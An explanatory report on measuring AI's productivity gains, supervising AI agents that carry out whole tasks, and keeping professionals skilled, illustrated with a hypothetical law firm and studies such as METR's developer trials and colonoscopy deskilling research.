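Official figures often leave out the full cost of checking and repairing AI's work. Wu and colleagues make this point about statistics from Singapore, where 70.7 percent of firms that had adopted AI reported higher productivity. More of these firms reported redesigning roles (18.9 percent) than cutting staff (6.2 percent).

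### Planning the rollout

The law firm should start by recording a baseline. For a month, it notes how long each contract spends at each step, how long it waits between steps, how often the partner sends it back, and which errors are found later. Without the waiting times, the firm might speed up a step that wasn't delaying anyone.

The firm can then pilot the AI in "shadow mode", as Penda did with its comparison group. The software reviews live contracts and records its alerts, but no lawyer sees them. If it would have interrupted each lawyer thirty times a day, the firm can fix that before lawyers start ignoring the alerts.

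Next, the firm gives the tool to half of its lawyers, chosen at random, and to the rest three months later. It should randomise lawyers rather than contracts, because over several months a lawyer will start to apply what the AI has taught her to contracts she reads alone. The firm shouldn't judge the result on the first few weeks. Had Penda judged its tool after a month, it would have concluded that its clinicians were ignoring most of the serious alerts.

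Lawyers need to help design the tool from the start, because they know things the supplier doesn't, such as which alerts are pointless and when a warning is still useful. Someone should also watch them use the tool, since Penda discovered how slow its system was in practice only by watching it in use.

The firm should agree with the lawyers on how it will use the data. Records that show who needs coaching can also be used for surveillance. 虎嗅网 describes supervisors who used AI-generated reports on workload and error rates to question staff about drops in efficiency. A reasonable rule is to show each lawyer's figures only to her and her coach. The figures should count an ignored alert only if an independent reviewer considers the alert correct, so that lawyers aren't rewarded for simply obeying the AI.

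The firm then sets rules for overriding the AI and recovering from its mistakes. A lawyer should be able to reject a suggestion without permission, perhaps giving a one-line reason for serious ones. The firm names someone who can switch the system off, and keeps a way of working without it. It also records which version of the AI reviewed each contract. If the supplier updates the model on Tuesday and a lawyer notices on Friday that it now misses liability caps, the firm can find the 60 contracts the new version reviewed and check them again. Agents that work unattended for hours need stricter rules, because they can do much more before anyone notices a mistake.

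The partners also have to decide who benefits from the time saved, and they should first calculate it properly. Suppose the firm reviews 100 contracts a week, and the AI cuts the lawyer's time on each from 60 minutes to 30. If checking and repairs elsewhere take another 10 minutes per contract, the firm saves 33 hours a week, not 50. If it bills clients £200 an hour, they get the whole saving, and the firm loses about £6,700 a week in fees unless it changes how it charges or finds more work.

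Employees often get little of the benefit from AI. According to 虎嗅网, of the uses with a clear benefit in Anthropic's interviews, 55 percent raised the company's output, 19 percent cut its costs, and only 7 percent benefited employees directly. One executive found that staff were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs.

Staff have good reason not to report the time AI saves them if they may lose their jobs or get more work as a result. One Useful Thing's *Making AI Work* advises leaders to tell workers whether efficiency gains will lead to layoffs or growth, and how the company will reward or punish their use of AI. The law firm could promise its ten lawyers a third of the hours saved, about an hour each per week, for training or shorter days. This would give them a reason to report the savings accurately.

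## Supervising AI agents that carry out whole tasks

A lawyer who uses an AI tool to review contracts still goes through each contract herself. She could instead give the whole job to an AI agent, which would open the files, compare each contract with the client's policy, draft amendments and deliver 60 marked-up documents hours later. Her work would be to specify what the client will accept, answer the agent's questions and review the results.

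Many programmers already work this way, so most of the evidence comes from software. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about ten actions and produced 2,400 words of output per prompt, and a typical session had about four prompts. When users left most of the planning to Claude too, it took about 16 actions per prompt.

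### METR's trials with programmers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial of AI for programmers in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them 20 percent of their time.

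The slowdown was measured with tools that are now long out of date, and the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that 56 percent of the participants had never used Cursor, the main tool in the study. The gap of almost 40 points between what developers believed and what the researchers measured is more relevant today than the slowdown itself, because many companies still estimate AI's benefits by asking their staff.

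METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, give the results:

| | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
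| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later results are consistent with AI making no difference. But Becker and colleagues think the true speedup was probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. Cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made both problems worse.

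A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers hold back a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save 5 percent of the time on eight of them and 80 percent on the other two, for a total saving of 20 percent. If she keeps those two out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of 5 percent.

Agents also make it unclear how long a task takes. If a developer spends 20 minutes instructing an agent and checking its code, and works on something else while it runs for two hours, she could report either 20 minutes or two hours and 20 minutes. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the experiment's data, found speedups of 5 to 25 percent depending on the tasks and developers, though some of the higher figures are based on assumptions that favour a large speedup.

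### Measuring without taking AI away

One way around the problem is to compare two AI models rather than AI with no AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same AI training script run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to give up AI or choose which tasks to submit. However, the method can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. The study was also a pilot with a single task that is easy to score.

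Surveys give larger numbers. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast, but that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question defined value. Speed can rise more than value because people take on tasks that AI has made quick. A researcher may spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, though the project hardly needs one. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in value.

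A company can count finished work instead of relying on anyone's impression. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed about 700 companies, comparing those that adopted AI earlier with those that adopted it later or not at all. After companies introduced coding agents, their engineers wrote 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more batches of code for review. But the number of issues resolved, meaning that the code went into use, did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent.

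Much of the extra code was held up in review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of submissions needed revision. Companies chose when to adopt agents, so other changes at the same time could have affected these results, and the data end in March 2026. Even so, the study is a good reason for a firm to count the contracts it completes rather than the drafts its agents produce.

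### Anthropic's account of its own workforce

Anthropic, which relies on agents more than almost any other company, has studied its own workforce. In August 2026, its employees directed six hours of agent work for each employee hour, not counting fully autonomous agents, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits how much the agents can do.

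Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports two of the figures behind that conclusion. Agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Work on managing agents, which the study calls "meta-work", rose from 10 to 22 percent of employees' interactive sessions. Examples include writing specifications for groups of agents and setting up one agent to review another's output. (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) gives the 22 percent as a share of employees' time, which would be a much stronger finding.)

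An idle agent costs very little, and one that finishes at six in the evening can often wait until morning without delaying anybody, so waiting time isn't necessarily waste. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Keeping them busy matters when somebody needs the result, so a firm would learn more by measuring how long urgent work waits than how long agents sit idle.

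A stronger sign of overload is how long employees would need to read what their agents write. Hochstein lists the figures for one week of an employee's agent output, at 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours of reading |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

Much of the engineers' total is presumably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but with only 168 hours in a week, they would have to skip most of it anyway.

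Engineers' code commits (saved changes to the code) rose fivefold in about six months. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes a comparison of 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters added much more code, and people later deleted or reversed agents' code about as often as human code. However, the engineers chose when to adopt agents, so those who expected to gain most may have started first.

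Evidence from open-source projects is less favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (Alenezi, 2026) cites a study of 456,535 code submissions by agents, which projects accepted less often than submissions by people. Both findings could be true, since even if reviewers reject more of the agents' code, the code they accept may last as well as code written by people.

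More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that the code is as good as before and no wordier, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

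Anthropic was studying its own employees' use of a product it sells. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian article, outside researchers questioned the report's motives and framing when people expected the company to go public. It does include some unflattering details, such as an employee's complaint about "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. The report is better evidence of the problems of supervising many agents than of how much another company would gain.

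In an 11-week outside assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning.

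### How much the supervisor's expertise matters

In the Claude Code data, sessions went better when users knew more about the task, which suggests that expertise still matters for supervisors when agents do most of the execution. Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, based on how precise the user's directions were, what the user asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom. The comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and the user's broad occupation.

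| | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

When sessions ran into trouble, 4 percent of novices' sessions and 15 percent of experts' sessions still ended in verified success. "Verified" means there was hard evidence of success, such as code that passed its tests or a user who confirmed the result, so the other sessions didn't all fail.

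The expertise that mattered was knowledge of the subject rather than of programming. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert at a scripting task if she can state which rules the script must enforce and notices when it mishandles the end of the month. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time and everyone else 29 percent. A lawyer could therefore be a better choice than a programmer to direct an agent that builds a tool for checking contracts, though she may not notice if the tool stores clients' files insecurely.

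These differences may exaggerate the effect of expertise, because the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript. A user whose session goes badly has more chances to look confused. Experts may also be more likely to confirm that the result is right, which counts as evidence of success. Anthropic could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

### Several agents and one person

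Suppose a lawyer has several agents working on contracts for different clients, and one agent has no figure for how much liability its client will accept. The figure may be in an old file, or only the lawyer may know it. Horvitz's rule for one user and one service would weigh the value of asking against the interruption, but here the lawyer must also divide their attention among questions from the other agents.

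Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this situation in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. They divide time into periods. In each period, an agent can either search the records once or do a piece of work that doesn't depend on the missing information. It can also submit a question and carry on while it waits, and it withdraws the question if a search finds the answer first. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The aim is to minimise the total cost of delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

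An agent with other work to do can gain by asking early. In one of the paper's examples, each period of delay costs 1, as does each interruption and each answer, while a search costs 0.1. The person is available half the time. There is a 50 percent chance that the information is in the records, and one search is enough to find out. The average total costs are:

| | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
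| The agent has nothing else to do | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| The agent has one piece of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

Here is how the second row comes about. An agent that searches first pays 1.1 for that period. If it finds the answer, it needs one more period to do the other work, which costs 1. If it doesn't, it has to interrupt the lawyer (1), wait two periods on average (2) and use her time for an answer (1), and it does the other work while it waits:

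$$1.1+0.5\times 1+0.5\times 4=3.60$$

An agent that asks at once pays 1 for the interruption. Half the time the lawyer answers while the agent works, and the job is finished after one period at a further cost of 2. The rest of the time she is away, so the agent searches (1.1). It then either finds the answer and does its other work (1), or waits for her (3), which comes to 3.1 on average:

$$1+0.5\times 2+0.5\times 3.1=3.55$$

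The agent can do other work while it waits for an answer, but not while it searches the records. If it has no other work, it does better to search before interrupting anyone. Asking first saves very little in this example, and it raises the chance that the lawyer has to answer from 50 to 75 percent. Still, the example shows why a firm shouldn't judge agents only by how rarely they ask.

Choosing which question to answer first is harder. In another example, the person is always available, searches cost almost nothing, and three agents have no other work:

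| Agent | Cost of each period of delay | Chance of finding the answer itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only A and B, the lawyer should answer A first, for a total cost of 6.10, compared with 6.135 if she starts with B. When C joins them, she should answer B first, for a total cost of 7.36, compared with 7.65 if she starts with A. While she answers B, A will probably find its own answer, which leaves her free for C. If she started with A, both B and C would probably still need her afterwards.

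A and B are the same in both cases, so a score based only on each agent's own task would rank them the same way both times and be wrong once, which means no such score can be optimal in general. This is a problem in practice for firms that let agents label their own requests. One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to children who announce "I need my juice box opened" with the same urgency as a cut finger. More accurate labels would help, but a person or a program would still have to look at the whole queue.

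Finding the best plan for a long queue takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation that considers tasks two at a time:

$$\text{estimated cost}=\sum_i V_i+\sum_{i<j}\left(V_{ij}-V_i-V_j\right)$$

$V_i$ is the lowest cost of task $i$ if it has a person to itself, and $V_{ij}$ is the lowest cost of tasks $i$ and $j$ if they share one. The term in brackets is the extra cost of sharing. Suppose two agents can only wait for the lawyer, who is available half the time, and delay costs 4 per period for one agent and 1 for the other. She answers the agent with the higher delay cost first, so the other waits two extra periods on average, and sharing adds a cost of 2. In each period, the policy chooses the option with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future cost.

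On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, this policy came within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible cost on average and cost 18 to 31 percent less than three standard rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a smaller test with real AI agents handling purchases.

The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct. In a law firm, an agent might find a liability limit from 2019, treat it as current and withdraw its question to the lawyer, who would never learn that there had been any doubt. Agents should therefore record where they found each answer, and still ask when a wrong one would have serious consequences. The model also assigns the same penalty to the tenth interruption as to the first, although research on alert fatigue suggests that people respond less to each additional alert.

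### Deciding what to review

Even the strongest models still need someone to check their work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. But Chen and Stratton's results show how quickly checking everything can use up the gains. A firm can spend its experts' time better by matching the review to the damage a mistake could do:

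| Review | When to use it | In software | In the law firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve before the agent acts | Nobody can undo the action | Deleting customer data | Sending an offer to the other side |
| Read in full | One mistake could do serious harm | Code that handles payments | Changes to liability clauses |
| Read a random sample | Mistakes are cheap to correct | Renaming and reformatting | Sorting incoming contracts |

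Checking a random sample of an agent's work is a good way to find common errors, but it often misses rare ones. If an agent sorts 600 contracts and a lawyer finds no mistakes in a random sample of 60, up to about 5 percent of the contracts could still be misfiled. That error rate may be acceptable for filing. But if one of the 600 contracts contained a disastrous clause, the sample would have only a one in ten chance of including it.

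Reviewing an agent's plan before it starts work often takes less time than fixing the result. Suppose an expert can read the plan for a six-hour job in ten minutes, one plan in five is wrong, and if she doesn't read a wrong plan, she spends an hour reviewing the result before she notices the mistake. Reading each plan then takes ten minutes and saves her 12 on average, and the agent also finishes sooner.

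Programmers can automate part of the review by running tests, and other professionals can sometimes do the same. The law firm could have software check that every amended contract still contains a liability cap and that the figure matches the client's policy. The lawyer should decide what to test for, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may write tests that confirm its misunderstanding. The lawyer should also decide what to check when one agent reviews another, because the reviewing agent may make the same mistakes, which is more likely if both run on the same model.

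### Supervising without reading everything

Managers don't read everything their staff produce. A partner at a law firm can be responsible for ten lawyers without seeing most of their emails, because she knows which of them are careful and expects them to bring her anything unusual. She has less basis for trusting agents in this way, because the supplier may replace the model overnight and, as the juice-box complaint suggests, an agent may be poor at signalling what deserves her attention.

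An expert who can't read everything AI agents produce can still supervise them if she decides what they should do, reads the parts where a mistake would be serious, and can stop or reverse the work. She also needs evidence about the parts she doesn't read, and enough skill to recognise a mistake. By that standard, an engineer who specifies a payment system, chooses its tests and reads the code that moves money still has a substantive role, even if she never opens most of the files. If she only approves whatever arrives, the company has automated the job and she supervises it in name only.

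A firm can test which of these it has by planting errors. Suppose it adds 20 known mistakes to a batch of agents' drafts before anything goes to a client, and the reviewer finds 15 of them and 30 real ones. If real mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones, she catches about three quarters of them, so the drafts had about 40 real mistakes and still contain about ten. Real mistakes are often subtler, so the firm should treat ten as a minimum. If she finds only two of the 20, the firm should give her fewer agents to supervise or stop counting her approval as a check.

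## Keeping experts skilled and training new ones

A lawyer who can spot mistakes in an agent's draft probably learned how by writing hundreds of contracts herself. If agents write the contracts, she gets less practice, and her trainees may never get any. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits forty years ago.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators, who mostly watch for faults and take over when something goes wrong. But skills fade without use, so even a once-experienced operator may lack skill after years of monitoring. Operators also have to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators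 rarely get to practise. She added that the operators of her time had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

AI could affect professionals' skills in three ways, which call for different remedies:

- An expert loses a skill she once had.
- A learner never acquires it.
- Someone performs well with the tool but is no more capable without it.

### Losing a skill

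The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months before and after this change, 1,443 in total. The 19 doctors had about 28 years' experience on average. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

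The doctors probably had not forgotten how to find adenomas, because they had hardly stopped practising without AI. The centres switched the AI on and off by date, and the doctors did 648 unassisted examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. If the AI was responsible, it more likely made them less attentive on days without it, which is close to what Budzyń and colleagues suspect.

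Something other than AI may also have lowered detection. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so they may have been hurrying. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than before the centres introduced it. Lost skill, busier doctors or different patients could explain that.

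Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also took part in a Norwegian trial that tested the question more directly. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

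| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors showed no significant change. The less experienced ones did better with the AI, but showed no significant improvement over their starting point after it was removed. Their final detection rate looks higher than their first mainly because three doctors with low rates did few examinations in the final phase.

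This is better evidence than the Polish study, but it doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. A hospital can't assume that AI will erode its specialists' skills, but it has good reason to keep measuring how well they perform without it.

### Never acquiring it

The evidence that AI can interfere with learning is stronger, because it comes from a randomised experiment, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half could use an AI assistant that would write all the code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

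The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the others. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, or working out why code fails. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. At every level of experience, those who worked without AI scored higher on average. So an experienced professional who moves into a new area may, like a trainee, learn less when using AI.

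Results varied greatly with how people used the AI:

| Use of the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
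| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 percent, as good as the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33 percent. But the participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. The 86 percent comes from only two people. Participants took the quiz right after the task, so it didn't measure how much either group remembered a month later.

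A supervisor may not be able to tell from finished work whether a trainee uses AI alongside practice or instead of it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website that doesn't enforce any limit on AI, and linked them to the entry lists of supervised contests that ban AI. The results are consistent with the contests admitting people who use AI alongside practice and screening out those who use it instead of practice. Both groups can produce the same output with AI. A partner who sees only a trainee's AI-assisted drafts has the same difficulty telling them apart, and needs an occasional test without AI.

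### Performing well only with the tool

The less experienced Norwegian doctors improved only while the AI was on. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues found something similar among consultants at Boston Consulting Group, most of whom had no coding experience. The researchers gave a random group ChatGPT and 20 minutes of training, and gave the rest equivalent training in using public websites. Each consultant then had 90 minutes for each of two data-science tasks.

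In a study by Wiles and colleagues, consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding than those without it, 20 higher on statistics and 17 higher on prediction. When the consultants who had used ChatGPT later answered related technical questions without it, the researchers found no evidence that they knew more than the other group. They compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that makes someone stronger only while they wear it.

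Three hours is very little time to learn data science, so the result is weak evidence about people who use AI for a year. Many consultants also dropped out. Wiles and colleagues report that 986 entered the trial and 487 submitted work, though their abstract gives a sample of 573. The ChatGPT group also became worse than the other group at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve, a more troubling result for anyone who has to supervise AI.

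This is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which people say AI has widened their abilities. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. It classed 36.9 percent of their accounts as work that had been out of reach, and developers reported learning new skills along the way. Some surely did, but the consultants could also do new work without gaining any knowledge from it.

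Relying on AI for a skill does no harm if nobody needs that skill without the tool. A lawyer who has AI make a chart, for example, doesn't have to know how to program one. But relying on AI is a problem when she needs the skill to judge its work.

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some feared losing the coding skills they needed to check Claude's code, a problem Anthropic (2025) calls the "paradox of supervision". One security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of idea a talented junior might have, with a problem only someone experienced would see. Another senior engineer felt safe using Claude because they usually knew what the answer should look like, but would have worried more early in their career.

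More than half of those surveyed used Claude for debugging every day, and Shen and Tamkin found the largest learning gap in debugging. But the survey recorded fears of losing skills, not measured losses, and the answers weren't anonymous.

### Fewer places to learn

People also need jobs in which to learn. Wilmers and colleagues report that juniors have been making up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hires. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the full report, juniors fell from 27 to 9 percent of technical hires after early 2025, and from 21 to 14 percent of technical staff. The company tripled in size and hired more technical staff than before, so the number of juniors hired fell less sharply than their share. If technical hiring had also tripled, Anthropic would have hired as many juniors as before.

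AI probably explains some of this change. In an April 2026 survey that 华尔街见闻 describes, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. The number of juniors also grew more slowly in roles where staff used Claude for more complex work. But Anthropic may also find it easier to attract experienced people now that it is famous.

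Elsewhere, the causes are harder to separate. Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026) cites a report by the investment firm SignalFire that puts entry-level hiring at 12 large technology companies about 65 percent below 2019. That comparison starts three years before ChatGPT and spans the pandemic hiring boom and the rise in interest rates. Material Tech also points to a change in how Section 174 of the US tax code treats research costs, which took effect around the time of several large job cuts. Interest rates and taxes affect the cost of senior programmers too, so they don't directly explain a shift from juniors to seniors. But any hiring freeze hurts newcomers most, because they don't already have a job.

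State of AI summarises a March 2026 study by Anthropic, which found that after ChatGPT's release, 22- to 25-year-olds became 14 percent less likely to find jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI. People over 25 saw no similar fall in the same occupations. The researchers called the result "barely statistically significant". Given this result and the US Census Bureau's larger estimate for young workers, AI has probably had some effect, but nobody has a reliable figure for its share of the decline. The labour market as a whole shows little sign of an effect. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, saw no significant one there in July, according to Fortune (2026).

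Even a modest cut in junior hiring can leave a firm short of senior staff years later. Suppose a law firm has 20 senior lawyers who each stay for 20 years, so one leaves every year. If training takes eight years and one trainee in three stays to become senior, the firm has to hire three trainees a year. If it hires only one, the trainees it already has will fill the vacancies for eight years. After that, it can replace only one in three departing seniors, and any extra trainees it hires then will need another eight years. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) calls this the "skill pipeline problem" and adds that the remaining juniors may learn less because they use AI.

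A single firm may not be able to solve this problem. If a firm pays to train juniors and its rivals don't, the rivals can hire the juniors away once they are useful.

### What a firm can do about it

None of these studies compares remedies directly, so a firm has to choose on fairly thin evidence.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Regular work without AI | Follows from how skills fade, but Polish doctors' detection fell despite it | Slower work, and some clients or patients lose the AI's help |
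| Attempting the case first | Programmers who asked only about concepts did well on the quiz, but they chose that method | Extra time on each case |
| Tools that teach | Programmers who asked for explanations did well, but there were only five | Time spent reading explanations |
| Juniors reviewing AI drafts with a senior | No direct test | The senior's time |

Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. After the Polish study, experts also called for regular practice without AI, The Decoder reports. Practising without AI on real patients can mean missing polyps. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found a polyp in about eight more patients per 100 with the AI than before they had it. Practising on old recordings with known answers is safer and gives the doctor immediate feedback. A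 law firm can use past contracts in the same way.

The firm will have to supervise these sessions. In early versions of the Trio experiment, 25 to 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

Attempting the case first looks like the best starting point for trainees. In Everett's trial, doctors who judged first were no more accurate, but the trial didn't measure learning. A trainee could draft a few clauses each week before looking at the AI's version, and use the AI from the start on everything else. She would then have her own mistakes to fix, and the drafting would take perhaps two extra hours a week.

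Teaching tools are easy to add, and Claude Code and ChatGPT already have learning modes. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback prompting users to reflect on their thinking leads them to hand less of it to an AI assistant. But users who do more of the thinking themselves won't necessarily learn more, and a trainee with a deadline may turn the learning mode off.

Juniors could regain some of the teaching that AI displaces by reviewing AI drafts with a senior colleague. Several of Anthropic's engineers said that juniors now took their questions to Claude instead of to senior colleagues. In these reviews, juniors should mark the errors before the senior points them out, because otherwise they only watch someone else review. At £300 an hour, a weekly hour of a partner's time costs about £14,000 over 46 weeks, which is a lot for one trainee but reasonable for a group of five.

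### Skills that can go

Some of Anthropic's engineers weren't worried about losing skills. One admitted to getting worse at software engineering but expected to recover the skills if they were ever needed. Another doubted that coding would ever go back to the way it was. Programmers have given up skills before, such as managing a computer's memory by hand, which few now do.

Bainbridge offers a way to decide whether operators need to keep their manual skills. If a plant can shut down cheaply and safely, it should do so automatically, and nobody needs the skill to rescue it. If it can fail within seconds, the response also has to be automatic because no operator could react in time. Manual skill matters when the process has to continue and a person has enough time to help. For professional work, the firm also has to ask whether anyone needs the skill to check the AI.

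| Skill | If the AI is unavailable | To check the AI's work | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting legal citations | The work can wait | Other software can check the format | Let it go |
| Measuring a lung nodule by hand | Most scans can wait a day | The radiologist must see whether the outline is right | Stop routine measuring, but practise judging outlines |
| Finding a dangerous clause | A deal may close that afternoon | A lawyer has to recognise the clause | Keep practising |

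For skills in the last group, the firm can compare the cost of practice with the cost of the mistakes it might prevent. If ten lawyers each practise for two hours a month and their time is worth £200 an hour, the practice costs £48,000 a year. If a missed clause costs £500,000, the practice would have to prevent about one every ten years to pay for itself.

The firm should also test whether its lawyers are keeping the skill. It should use the whole group's results, because one lawyer's score on 40 contracts will vary too much by chance. Even with more than 1,000 colonoscopies in each phase, the Norwegian trial couldn't rule out a five-point fall among experienced doctors.

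The engineer who expected old skills to come back may be right, but a trainee can't recover skills she never had. She may also need to practise work that the firm no longer does by hand for clients. If lawyers learn to notice a missing clause by drafting contracts, trainees should still draft some themselves, even if an agent writes the first draft of every contract that reaches a client.
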